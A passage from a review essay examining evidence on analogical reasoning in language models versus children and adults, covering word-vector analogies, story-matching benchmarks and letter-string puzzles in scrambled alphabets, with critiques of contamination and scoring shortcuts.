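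All four checks can be put to a language model as text. The first tells us little, because a current model almost certainly has the words "rain" and "frog". It is more useful with a vision-language model, which may have misidentified what a photograph shows. The second and third are easier to run on a model than on a child. Starr and colleagues asked each child about 20 test questions in a session of about 15 minutes, whereas a model can answer thousands of variations. But contamination is harder to rule out, because a model's training data is harder to search than Eleanor's last ten turns, which Gaskins and colleagues checked.

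Tests of what children infer from metaphors need to rule out word association. In *Preschoolers and adults make inferences from novel metaphors*, Zhu and Gopnik (2022) studied what children can learn from a metaphor, and a later version of the work used invented words. Three-year-olds who were told that "Blickets are eyes" judged that blickets would help you see things rather than chop things. Because the word is invented, nobody can have heard the answer before. But "eyes" occurs more often with "see" than with "chop", so association alone would give a child or a model the right answer. A stricter test would offer two answers associated with eyes, such as helping you see and having lashes.

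Other evidence about children has no good equivalent in a text-only model. The model can't act out an ending with toys, and if it describes the action in words, the test becomes one of verbal explanation again. Nor can anyone watch whether it steps around the frogs on the pavement. The order of difficulty may also differ. Children find it easier to choose a meaning than to explain one, so a good explanation from a five-year-old is impressive. A language model has read many explanations of metaphors, so it may explain one well and still choose the wrong meaning.

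## Analogies between words and between stories

The shortest test of analogy gives three words and asks for a fourth, as in "horse is to stable as chicken is to what?" *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?* (Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues, 2025) reports that adults usually answer "coop", but young children often say "egg". A child who ignores the first pair and says whatever goes best with "chicken" will tend to say "egg". Word association gives the wrong answer here but the right one on many other items, so it is the main shortcut to rule out. It can also produce right answers in tests that use whole stories, which makes those tests similarly hard to interpret.

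### Solving analogies by arithmetic

A computer can solve some of these problems by adding and subtracting word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers computed from the contexts in which a word appears, so words used in similar ways get similar lists. In 1973, long before anyone could compute such lists from huge amounts of text, Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed that concepts are like points in a space and that a relation is the step from one point to another. To solve a:b::c:?, the solver takes the step from a to b and repeats it from c, so that the four points form a parallelogram.

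The step seldom ends exactly on a word, so the program looks for the nearest one. It chooses the word *w* that maximises

cos(*w*, *b* − *a* + *c*).

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Calculating it means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors, adding up the products, and dividing the total by the product of the vectors' lengths.

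Real word vectors have hundreds of unlabeled numbers. A simplified vector might have only three, which measure how much a word has to do with horses, poultry and buildings.

| Word | Horses | Poultry | Buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| stable | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| chicken | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| coop | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| egg | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Starting at "chicken" and taking the step from "horse" to "stable" leads to (3 − 4 + 0, 0 − 0 + 4, 3 − 1 + 1) = (−1, 4, 3). The cosine with this point is 0.97 for "coop", 0.90 for "chicken" and 0.78 for "egg", so the program returns "coop". A program that picked the nearest word to "chicken" without using the first two words would return "egg", whose cosine with "chicken" is 0.97, compared with 0.86 for "coop".

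In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues showed that adding and subtracting word vectors computed from real text could solve analogies. In their best-known example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a vector close to the one for "queen". Analogies of this kind then became a standard test of word vectors.

### Words the program may not choose

The usual version of the test bars the program from answering with any of the three words in the question. This rules out answers nobody would accept, such as "chicken", but it can also hide a failure. If the vector for "stable" were (2, 0, 2), the step from "horse" to "stable" would be as long as before but would point in a different direction, and repeating it from "chicken" would lead to (−2, 4, 2). The nearest word would now be "chicken", with a cosine of 0.89, followed by "coop" with 0.87 and "egg" with 0.82. Because "chicken" isn't allowed, the program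 would still answer "coop" and be marked correct.

This often happens with real vectors. *Deconstructing Word Embeddings* (2019) reports Linzen's finding that, on a widely used set of analogies from Google, accuracy fell to zero in 9 of the 15 categories without the exclusion. According to *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020), the program mostly returns the third word of the question. The paper attributes this to steps that differ too much from one pair of words to the next, and finds that short steps don't explain it.

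Once the third word is excluded as an answer, the program often picks its nearest neighbour, and in some categories that neighbour is nearly always right. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) gives the example of "debug" and "debugging" followed by "scream". The closest word to "scream" may well be "screaming", in which case the program doesn't need the first pair. For plural nouns, choosing the nearest neighbour of the third word was right 70% of the time, and the arithmetic improved on this by only 10%. Linzen therefore recommended comparing the arithmetic with methods that ignore the first pair, and running the analogies backwards, since a consistent step should work equally well in both directions.

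Rogers, Drozd and Li found in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (2017) that two better-performing methods also depended on how similar the vectors were to begin with. The content of the tests is also a problem because, as Petersen and colleagues point out, the best-known collections consist largely of grammatical pairs such as "try" and "trying". Anyone can make the same change to the meaningless word "zoop" to get "zooping", so success on such items is weak evidence of a grasp of relations between things in the world.

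### The answers people give and the answers they prefer

Psychologists also had doubts about the parallelogram. In 2020 Peterson, Chen and Griffiths compared its predictions with people's answers to a large set of word analogies. It predicted the most popular answers fairly well, but ranking words by their similarity to the analogy's third word better predicted the full range of answers. People seemed to rely on association more than the theory allowed.

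Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, suspected that people might recognise good analogies but be poor at producing them. They gave the same 846 problems to six language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and collected 40 answers per problem from each. They then had 390 people rate, from 1 to 7, how well a sample of the human and machine answers preserved the relation.

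On average, raters scored the answers of five of the six models higher than people's, but by at most 0.18 points. Most of this difference came from the weaker answers that some people gave. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answer to each problem, no model did reliably better than people and two did slightly worse. Models still gave some impressive answers, such as "shock" for "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?", which raters scored at 6.38. The best human answer, "chaos", scored 5.62.

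Fit to the parallelogram, which Liu and colleagues measured in GloVe, a standard set of word vectors separate from the language models, helped to predict these ratings. The better a model's answers fitted the parallelogram compared with people's answers to the same problem, the more raters tended to prefer the model's answers. Similarity to the third word was associated with slightly lower ratings after accounting for the parallelogram. Yet this similarity was a better overall predictor than the parallelogram of which words people and models produced, although Liu and colleagues note that much of the parallelogram's poor performance came from a small number of answers that it predicted very badly. Association may therefore have more to do with how an answer comes to mind than with how good it seems afterwards.

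Liu and colleagues also adjusted the GloVe vectors by training on 123,454 other analogies, so that they formed more exact parallelograms. The method's first choice then matched 9.8% of human answers, up from 4.8%, and 13.0% of the models' answers, up from 6.3%. The correlation between its predictions and the human ratings rose from 0.16 to 0.24. These results give the method only modest support. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in ratings, and a method whose first choice so rarely matches the answers given can't fully explain how people or models solve analogies. The study also doesn't show that language models do this arithmetic internally, since their own internal vectors predicted the ratings less well than GloVe did.

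### Comparing models with children

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 on four sets of multiple-choice word analogies, along with letter and digit puzzles. GPT-3 did as well as people or better on three of the word sets and slightly worse on the fourth. The researchers took its answer to be the option it gave the highest probability as a continuation of the problem. A strong association between the third word and the right option would raise that option's probability even if the first pair of words had no effect.

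Johnson and colleagues tested how much of the models' success could come from association. They used 872 Dutch analogies from an online learning platform, where 14,006 children aged 7 to 12 had solved them as a game. Each analogy came with five options, all associated with the third word, so a player could not find the answer just by knowing it was related to that word. The researchers gave the analogies to eight models and 120 adults. Then they removed the first pair and asked what went with the third word alone. Finally, they recalculated each model's score on the full analogies, leaving out those it had solved from the third word alone.

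| Model | Full analogies | Third word only | Full analogies not solved from the third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 60% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 58% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 62% | 73% |
| Aya | 67% | 49% | 54% |
| RobBERT | 56% | 29% | 51% |

Guessing would score 20%. All eight models did at least as well as the children on the full analogies, and the top three in the table did about as well as adults. Progress was quick. In an earlier, 2023 version of the study, six models performed only at around the children's level.

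Johnson and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on association. The middle column shows only that association could have produced most of the right answers. Adults who saw only the third word chose the right option 57% of the time, almost as often as the best models, and few people would conclude that adults can't solve "horse is to stable as chicken is to coop" properly. Many of the items have an answer that stands out. The right-hand column is more informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 80% of the analogies it had failed with the third word alone, so it must have been using the first pair somehow. On those same analogies, 12-year-olds averaged 44% and 7-year-olds 15%. The 7-year-olds would have done better by guessing, which suggests that a tempting wrong option drew them away from the right one, as "egg" does.

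When models chose a wrong option, it was usually not the one most children had chosen. The errors of GPT-4o and Gemini were somewhat closer to those of adults, but only four adults had answered each item, so this result is preliminary. Most models, like the children, did worse when the two pairs came from distant subjects or when a wrong option was strongly associated with the third word. Claude was the exception, as neither factor reliably affected its performance.

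### Stories that differ only in their causes

A story can contain the higher-order relations that Gentner considers central to analogy, such as one event causing another. In 1993 she, Rattermann and Forbus published stories that test whether people notice these relations. In one, a teacher wants a pay rise, but the principal raises his own salary and says there is no money for the teachers, so she sets fire to his office in revenge. The solver must choose which of two other stories is more analogous. In the correct choice, a sailor wants leave, the captain announces a holiday for himself alone, and the sailor blows up the captain's cabin in revenge. In the incorrect choice, the impatient sailor tries to blow up the cabin first, and only then does the captain announce his holiday and order everyone else to stay and repair the ship.

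Both sailor stories contain the same people, explosion and holiday, but the unfairness causes the revenge only in the correct one. A solver who relies on the characters or the separate events should therefore find it hard to choose between them.

Webb and colleagues gave 18 such problems to GPT-3 and to 54 students. When the characters and setting differed from those of the original story, as in the sailor example, the students chose the right story about 85% of the time, while GPT-3's score was not reliably better than guessing. This was the only part of the study in which people clearly beat the model. GPT-4, released soon afterwards, did better.

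In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) noted that GPT-4 had solved 16 of the 18 problems when the correct story came first but only 11 when it came second. When they repeated the test, it solved all 18 with the correct story first and 13 with it second. The roughly 240 people they tested scored 78% in either order. If researchers test only one order, a model that favours the first option will look better or worse than it is. Testing both orders, as Webb and colleagues had done, avoids this problem, but averaging the two scores still hides the bias.

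Lewis and Mitchell also found a possible shortcut in the stories themselves. In one problem, a mule sees some pears, suspects they are rotten, decides to get some to find out, and can't reach them. The right match is about a girl who sees some records, suspects they are bad, decides to buy them to find out, and can't afford them. It follows the original almost sentence by sentence. The wrong match has the same girl and records, but its sentences come in a different order. A solver could therefore choose correctly by comparing the stories sentence by sentence, without considering why anything happened.

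To remove this clue, they rewrote the correct stories so that the events and causes stayed the same but the sentences no longer ran in parallel. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%, and people's fell from 78% to 70%. Whether GPT-4's accuracy really fell more than people's is uncertain, because GPT-4 gave only 36 answers in each condition and its drop amounts to five of them. The drop in people's accuracy is based on 720 answers per condition and suggests that the parallel sentences had been helping people too, so the human score on the original stories isn't a pure measure of analogy either.

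Inani, Kabra and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models*, used BERT to turn each of these stories into a single vector and chose whichever candidate was closer to the original. This method picked the right story 78% of the time, although the margins were small. They then ran four language models 100 times on each problem, with the right story first in half of the runs. GPT-4o scored 82% and the largest version of Llama 3.1 they tried scored 85%, about the same as people. Scores in the eighties are therefore not much better than those from comparing overall similarity, which doesn't involve matching the causes in the stories.

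The models also tended to find different problems hard than people did. Only the small GPT-4o-mini's success across the 18 problems correlated reliably with people's. In one problem on which models did much worse than people, a mockingbird sings all summer and then offers a squirrel a song in return for some seeds, but the squirrel refuses because the singing is terrible. In the right match, a mother refuses her son a loan because his gift is junk, and in the wrong match she refuses because he has been wasting his time while she worked. Inani and colleagues suggest that the models lose track of the reason for the refusal. The models may also have been following Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper, in which the ant refuses to help because the grasshopper wasted the summer singing. That is the reason given in the wrong match, so a solver who half-remembered the fable would be drawn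 to that match.

Inani and colleagues had a model write hints about each problem and then answer with the hints in view. Scores rose to 89% for GPT-4o and 92% for Llama. But the hint in their printed example nearly gives the answer away. In it, the model writes that the sailor's revenge in one story resembles the teacher's, and that events in the other seem out of order. In such cases the model compares the stories while writing the hint, then mostly reads the answer from it in the second step.

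### Stories in which appearance misleads

In Gentner's stories, the two candidates have about the same surface similarity to the original. In a harder design, the correct story has the same relations as the original but different characters and a different setting, while the distractor has similar characters and a similar setting but different relations. A solver that relies on surface similarity should therefore score below chance.

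Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues (2023) built *ARN*, a set of 1,096 problems, of which 254 have this design and the rest are easier versions for comparison. They started from short stories that other researchers had collected to illustrate proverbs, and treated two stories as analogous if they illustrated the same proverb. For example, a story about a woman who trains hard and wins a marathon medal could go with one about a pianist who practises for years before a first concert, since both fit "no pain, no gain". The distractor might be about another marathon runner but have a different moral. They measured surface similarity by comparing the characters, relationships, actions, goals and locations in each pair of stories.

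The table gives the percentage of right answers in each version. "Sentence vectors" means choosing the story whose overall vector is closer to the original's.

| Right story looks | Wrong story looks | Sentence vectors | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| similar | different | 84.3 | 94.0 | 98.6 |
| similar | similar | 71.5 | 92.5 | 97.2 |
| different | different | 12.6 | 57.1 | 96.8 |
| different | similar | 1.0 | 29.1 | 91.4 |

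The sentence vectors' scores fell so sharply largely because of how Sourati and colleagues made the test. For the bottom two rows, they used vectors of this kind to find the *least* similar story with the same proverb. GPT-4's 29% is more informative, because guessing would have given 50%. The model chose the lookalike more often than not, and its results were similar whether the researchers asked for the more analogous story or the more similar one. Human scores, which came from two research assistants who each did 120 problems, barely changed.

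The bottom row would be misleading by itself. The right story there nearly always looks less like the original, so a solver that always picked the less similar story would score almost 100%. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model than GPT-4, got 75% in that row but only about 61% in the top two, where the problems were easy for nearly every other solver. Sourati and colleagues credit its training on question answering. But a preference for the less similar story would produce much the same pattern, and comparing all four rows is the only way to notice it.

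A shared proverb is also a looser standard than structure mapping. The marathon runner and the pianist both succeed through effort, but one may have a mentor and the other a rival, with no counterpart for either in the other story. A solver can match the morals without working out which characters correspond, so ARN is a better test of whether a model can look past surface features to find a common theme than of whether it can map one story onto another in detail.

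In *AnaloBench*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether analogies are harder to find in longer texts. They wrote 340 short items, such as "You can't pour from an empty cup" and "A fallen tree cannot provide shade", and had GPT-4 expand them into stories of about 10 and 30 sentences. The solver chose the best match from four options. The writers avoided repeating words or topics between matching items, but they drew the wrong options at random from unrelated groups rather than choosing misleadingly similar ones.

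With single sentences, GPT-4 scored 89% and people 96%. At 10 sentences the scores were 67% and 73%, and at 30 sentences 61% and 73%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the gap between people and models grows with length. It clearly grew for the weaker models, but the evidence for GPT-4 is weak. The human score for the longest stories comes from only 30 problems, so the gap at that length is equivalent to about four answers, and the three people who did the problems discussed their disagreements. People also lost more than 20 points between 1 sentence and 10, and some of the added detail may have obscured the original analogy. In a harder version, models had to find up to ten matches among 200 stories, and apart from GPT-4 Turbo with single sentences they did little better than chance. There are no human scores for this version because Ye and colleagues couldn't afford to test people on it.

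*StoryAnalogy* (Cheng, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) is an even larger collection, with 24,000 pairs of stories. On multiple-choice questions made from it, ChatGPT scored around 30%, while people scored more than 85%.

All of these story results come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Donvito and Lieto wrote in 2026 that no one had systematically tested newer systems such as GPT-5.2 on analogy and metaphor. Liu and colleagues have partly filled this gap for word analogies, but there seems to be no similar work on stories. Models have improved so much since GPT-4 that its 29% on ARN can't be used to predict a current model's score. If a current model did well, contamination would be a serious worry, because Gentner's stories have been in print since 1993 and the newer collections are freely available online.

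### Using one story to solve another

Choosing the right story shows at most that a solver has noticed a similarity. Conceptual transfer requires using that similarity, and Webb and colleagues tested this informally in GPT-3 with a problem that Gick and Holyoak made famous among psychologists. A doctor wants to destroy a tumour with radiation, but a ray strong enough to do so would also damage the healthy tissue around it. Few people think of the solution, which is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. More do after reading about a general who can't send his whole army down one mined road to a fortress, so he sends small groups along many roads.

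Given only the medical problem, GPT-3 suggested injecting a source of radiation into the tumour. After the story about the general, it proposed the converging rays, and it matched the army to the rays and the dictator in the fortress to the tumour. When the researchers added two irrelevant stories, GPT-3 proposed the injection again until they prompted it to consider the earlier text. People in the original experiments had needed the same reminder.

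Training-data contamination could explain some of this. The stories of the general and the doctor appear together in many discussions of analogy, so a prompt containing one could lead the model to recall the other without mapping between them. GPT-3 failed when it saw the medical problem alone, but that doesn't rule out recall, because the general's story may have been the cue it needed. Webb and colleagues got similar results with source stories from a different study, which is slight evidence against contamination, although those stories were also in print.

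Webb and colleagues then gave GPT-3 a problem that psychologists had devised for children, which is to move gumballs from one bowl to another that is out of reach, using things such as a cardboard tube, a walking cane and a sheet of posterboard. Children were more likely to find a solution if they had first heard a story about a genie who moved jewels between two bottles in a similar way. When asked, GPT-3 could list the main correspondences between the genie's problem and the gumball problem. But its solutions were elaborate and mechanically nonsensical, with no clear way to get the gumballs across. Webb and colleagues attribute this failure to GPT-3's poor grasp of physical objects, not to its ability to map. Even if they are right, GPT-3 did not use its correct mapping to find a workable solution, so listing correspondences is not enough to show transfer.

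## Letter-string analogies in altered alphabets

Words and stories carry associations that can lead a solver to the right answer without any mapping. In the 1980s the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised puzzles that avoid most of these associations by using strings of letters. In a typical puzzle, the solver is told that *abc* changes to *abd* and must decide what *ijk* changes to.

Most people answer *ijl*, taking the rule to be "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". But *ijd* also fits the example if the rule is "replace the last letter with d", and leaving *ijk* unchanged fits if the rule is "change any c to a d". Petersen and colleagues accept that such literal rules are valid, so the puzzles have better and worse answers rather than a single correct one. The argument for *ijl* is that its rule uses a relation between c and d, while the other rules only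 describe which letters changed.

Harder puzzles require what Hofstadter called conceptual slippage, in which the solver replaces one concept with a related one. Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, lists several that start from the same change of *abc* to *abd*. In *ppqqrrss*, a pair of letters can count as a single letter, which gives *ppqqrrtt*. In *srqp*, which runs backwards, "next letter" can become "previous letter", which gives *srqo*. The puzzle *xyz* is harder still, because nothing follows z. A solver could go back to the start of the alphabet and answer *xya*. More neatly, the solver could treat z as the mirror image of a, work from the other end of the string, and replace x with the letter before it to get *wyz*.

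### How Copycat solved them

Hofstadter and Mitchell wrote the program Copycat to solve these puzzles. It keeps the strings in a workspace, along with any structure it has found in them so far. According to *Analogy-Making as a Core Primitive in the Software Engineering Toolbox* (2020), many small programs called codelets find this structure. Given *abc*, *abd* and *ijk*, one codelet might record that b follows a, and another might build a bridge between c and k because both come last.

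A network of linked concepts, the Slipnet, guides the search. When a codelet finds that one letter follows another, the concept "successor" becomes active, and codelets that look for more successors become more likely to run. Other codelets test how well these findings fit together. *Reimplementation and Reinterpretation of the Copycat Project* (2018) also describes temperature, which controls how much the program leaves to chance. Once Copycat has a consistent set of bridges, it applies the rule to *ijk*. Its answer depends on which codelets happened to run and which parts of the strings they examined, so it can give different answers to the same puzzle on different runs.

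The Structure-Mapping Engine, by contrast, starts from descriptions that somebody has already written. Mitchell argues that people don't first describe a situation and then map it, and that how they describe it depends on what they are trying to map it to.

### GPT-3 against students

Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 letter-string problems in the ordinary alphabet, in the same study that covered word analogies and stories. The first string in each problem changed in one of six ways: it gained the next letter at the end, had its last letter replaced by the next in the alphabet, had its first letter replaced by the previous one, lost a repeated letter, had an out-of-place letter corrected, or had its letters sorted. In the easiest problems, the solver applied the same change to another plain string. Others added up to three complications, such as doubled letters, reversed order or irrelevant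 x's between the letters.

GPT-3 beat the average of 57 students, mainly by scoring higher on the easiest problems. The types of problem that were hard for the students also tended to be hard for GPT-3, with a correlation of 0.7. GPT-3 also did well on problems that applied a change in letters to words, such as using *abc* → *abd* to change "cold cool warm". Its scores fell when the researchers left out the opening instruction or phrased the problem as a full sentence, but stayed within the students' range.

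Webb and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-3's training data might have included letter-string puzzles from the web, so they put more weight on digit matrices, a test they invented for the study. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid with the last cell empty. If the rows are 2 2 2, 5 5 5 and 6 6 blank, the answer is 6. Harder grids combine up to three rules, or form one column from the digits in the other two. GPT-3 beat the average of 40 students on every type of grid, although one student got everything right. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated the experiments with Mixtral-8x7B, a model that anyone can download. It also beat people on the digit matrices, but not on the letter strings.

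### The same rule in another alphabet

A test with new questions can still follow familiar conventions. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues created "counterfactual tasks" by keeping a task the same but changing a convention that people normally take for granted. For example, they asked for sums in base 9, where 7 + 5 is written 13. A model with a general procedure should do about as well on these tasks as on the originals, while a model that relies on the usual convention should do worse. GPT-4 and the other models they tested mostly stayed above chance but lost accuracy, which suggests that the models partly use general procedures and partly rely on the usual conventions.

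Letter-string analogies rely on the conventional order of the alphabet, which a test can change. Suppose an invented alphabet has five letters, in the order c, a, e, b, d. If *ca* changes to *ce*, what does *eb* change to? In this alphabet e follows a, so the last letter has moved forward by one. The letter after b is d, so the best answer is *ed*, though two other strategies give different answers.

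| Answer | How a solver could arrive at it |
|---|---|
| *ed* | Replace the last letter with the next one in the invented alphabet |
| *ec* | Remember that these puzzles usually want the next letter, and use the ordinary alphabet |
| *ee* | Replace the last letter with e, as in the example |

The invented alphabet shows whether a solver understands "next" as a position in whatever order applies or has merely learned that l follows k. In the ordinary alphabet, both kinds of solver give the same answers.

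### How far the scores fell

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tried this on GPT-3 with all 26 letters scrambled. They also widened the interval from one step to two, so that in the five-letter alphabet *ca* would change to *cb*, and *ae* to *ad*. GPT-3 got less than 10% right on four of the six kinds of change. It came close to its earlier level only when removing a repeated letter or sorting, where every letter of the answer is already in the string. But 121 students did about as well on the altered problems as on the ordinary ones. Hodel and West had shown GPT-3's results beforehand to Webb, who expected the altered problems to be much harder for people too.

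Lewis and Mitchell varied the alphabet more gradually. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols. They tested 263 people and three GPT models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one.

| Complications | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| One | 35.8 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
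| Two | 31.7 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 21.9 |
| Three | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |

On the easiest problems, people's accuracy hardly changed across alphabets, while the models' accuracy dropped, most of all with symbols. This result matters most for the dispute. The same pattern appeared more weakly with one or two complications, except that people's scores also fell sharply on problems that combined one complication with an alphabet of symbols. With three complications, people and models did badly in every alphabet, so there was little room for a further drop. The small gap between people and GPT-3 in the second row is misleading because the symbol problems lowered every average except GPT-3's. Lewis and Mitchell no longer had access to GPT-3 when they ran those problems.

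Models from other companies besides OpenAI showed the same pattern. In *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024), Stevenson and colleagues gave simple letter-string problems to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults, and four models that included Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. They then adapted the problems to the Greek alphabet and to a list of symbols. Lewis and Mitchell report that the models did poorly on these versions compared with people.

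### Whether the models had only failed to count

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that an altered alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. They argued that a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the new order by counting along the list, and that language models were known to count badly. When asked for the interval between two letters of the scrambled alphabet, GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time.

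The researchers then gave the scrambled problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. It did about as well as people, whereas GPT-4 without code had solved 21.7% of the problems. When told not to use code, the code-running version solved 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code. GPT-4 did somewhat better when it wrote out its reasoning without running code, but still did much worse than people.

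Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) posted an earlier version of the paper online that includes one of GPT-4's solutions. The scrambled alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t, and the problem is to change *kwbf* in the same way that *qahv* changes to *qahm*. GPT-4 wrote code to look up the positions of the letters in *qahv* and *qahm*, which are 12 13 14 15 and 12 13 14 17, counting from zero. It found that the last position had increased by two, looked up the letter two places after f, and answered *kwbt*. Nobody had told it to use code or positions. Because these problems were online before GPT-4's training data ended, the researchers also tried a new alphabet and got nearly the same results.

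The recovery was less complete than "about as well as people" may suggest. In that earlier version, GPT-4 with code solved 70 of 120 problems, and it gave the intended answer to none of the 20 in which a letter was out of place. The researchers also asked again whenever GPT-4 did not give a definite answer.

Still, the reply has some force. If counting is a separate skill from reasoning, giving a model a tool for it seems fair. But the code also turned a problem about a strange alphabet into one about ordinary numbers, which are about as familiar as anything in a model's training data. In the five-letter example, *ca* → *ce* becomes 12 → 13, and the solver only has to continue 34 in the same way. Webb and colleagues accept this description, but answer that people also solve strange problems by recasting them as familiar ones, and that GPT-4 found the new form by itself. This is a good answer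 to the charge that GPT-4 was reciting solutions, though it means conceding that the model wasn't working directly with the new order.

Lewis and Mitchell object that the problems don't require positions. Someone can see that d comes after b without knowing that b is fourth and d is fifth. They had also asked the models directly for the letter after or before a given one. Where letters had moved, GPT-4 named the next letter every time and the previous one 97% of the time. So for problems with an interval of one, it could produce the letter it needed when asked directly. In the analogy, the solver has to notice that the relation is "next" without being told.

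Webb and colleagues describe counting as an auxiliary task that supplies the inputs to analogical reasoning. This fits a system like the Structure-Mapping Engine, which needs a description before it can start. On Mitchell's view, noticing how the letters are related is part of making the analogy, so a model that needs code to notice it has failed at part of the task. The disagreement over GPT-4 is thus partly an older one about where analogy begins. Even if counting is only an auxiliary task, difficulty with it is a better excuse for failures on problems with an interval of two than for failures to see that one letter follows another.

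Lewis and Mitchell also found a drop in GPT-4's accuracy on digit matrices that counting can't explain. When they put the blank in a random cell instead of always at the end, which adds nothing to count, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, although it could say where the blank was in a simple grid. People's accuracy went from 71.5% to 77.1%. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to GPT-4 or to people. Moving the blank may have hurt GPT-4 because a blank at the end lets a model answer by continuing the text, as it learned to do in training. If so, moving the blank adds another demand separate from analogy, but the earlier scores also benefited from a convenient layout.

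### What the wrong answers had in common

Two solvers with the same score may make very different mistakes. Lewis and Mitchell sorted 184 human errors on the easiest letter-string problems by hand, along with about 160 from each of two models. The table shows the percentage of each solver's errors in each group. All the examples are wrong answers to "if *abcd* changes to *abce*, what does *ijkl* change to?"

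| Type of error | Example | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows another rule that fits | *ijke* | 38.6 | 22.0 | 5.8 |
| Follows a rule that doesn't fit | *ijklm* | 14.7 | 32.7 | 31.0 |
| Resembles the string, with no clear rule | *ijkq* | 34.2 | 42.7 | 55.5 |
| Unrelated to the string | *zyxb* | 12.5 | 2.7 | 7.7 |

More than a third of the human errors were defensible answers that the scoring didn't allow. GPT-4 sometimes found literal rules too, but none of the more inventive ones that people used. Both models sometimes applied a rule that doesn't fit by going back to the ordinary alphabet, the equivalent of answering *ec* in the five-letter puzzle. Very few people made this mistake, which is the most revealing one because it is direct evidence of the shortcut that the altered alphabet was meant to expose, although the researchers call their analysis preliminary.

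When GPT-4 used code, its errors looked more human. Webb and colleagues found that 38% of them followed a valid alternative rule, close to the 39% for people. But the 38% depends heavily on which problems GPT-4 still got wrong. In the earlier version of their paper, 22 of the 23 errors that followed an alternative rule came from sorting and from correcting a misplaced letter, two tasks that lend themselves to other rules. Code had removed most of the errors on other tasks. Lewis and Mitchell had sampled errors evenly across problem types, so the two percentages cover different mixes of problems and may be close by coincidence.

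### Newer models on the same problems

Lewis and Mitchell used simple prompts and left reasoning models for later work. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, tested five recent models on the scrambled-alphabet problems from Webb and colleagues' reply. Each model answered 1,200 problems at each setting, half at each of the two intervals.

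| Model | Interval of one | Interval of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

Long and colleagues don't mention giving any of the models a way to run code. All of the models except GLM-5.3 beat the 51.5% that people scored at the larger interval in Webb and colleagues' experiment. That baseline comes from 97 people recruited online, and Long and colleagues tested nobody new. It may also be low, since Hodel and West's students did about as well on these larger intervals as on ordinary problems. The choice of human comparison group matters for judging Qwen's 62.67%, but not GPT-5.4's near-perfect scores.

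The ranking of the models is less certain than their scores, because Long and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 at three levels of reasoning effort but the other models only at their default settings. With low effort, GPT-5.4 scored 89.33% at the smaller interval, slightly below Kimi-K3.

Several models had particular trouble correcting a misplaced letter. At the larger interval, Kimi-K3 scored 48% on this task, GLM-5.3 7% and Qwen 3%. The low scores could partly reflect the marking, which accepted only one answer. In an example from Lewis and Mitchell, *bfghi* changes to *efghi*, and the intended rule is to repair the sequence. Applied to *hirkl*, that rule gives *hijkl*, but "replace the first letter with e" also fits the example and gives *eirkl*. GPT-4 with code had mostly followed alternative rules on this task. Without a similar check of the newer models' errors, it is unclear how often Qwen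 failed to find a rule and how often it chose a different one. GPT-5.4 scored 98% on the same task at the smaller interval, so a model can find the intended rule.

GPT-3's sharp drop in scores is still good evidence that its earlier success depended on the alphabet being in its usual order. Given these results, though, it no longer supports the general claim that language models cannot apply a familiar relation in an unfamiliar order. If GPT-5.4 solved nearly all the problems without code, difficulty with counting cannot be a fixed limit of such models either.

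GPT-5.4's success is harder to interpret, because Long and colleagues used a single scrambled alphabet, which has been online with its problems since 2023. Although its order was unfamiliar to GPT-3, it may be in the training data of a model released in 2026. Contamination evidently wasn't enough for GLM-5.3 to do well, but it could have helped other models, and testing them on a newly scrambled alphabet would be an easy way to check. The scores also don't show whether GPT-5.4 worked with the new order directly or first converted the letters to numbers, as GPT-4 had done.

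The problems are also the easiest of their kind. Each applies one of six changes to another plain string, with no doubled letters, reversals or other complications. Hofstadter designed puzzles such as the *xyz* problem to study slippage, which none of these 1,200 problems requires.

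## Analogy puzzles in pictures and grids

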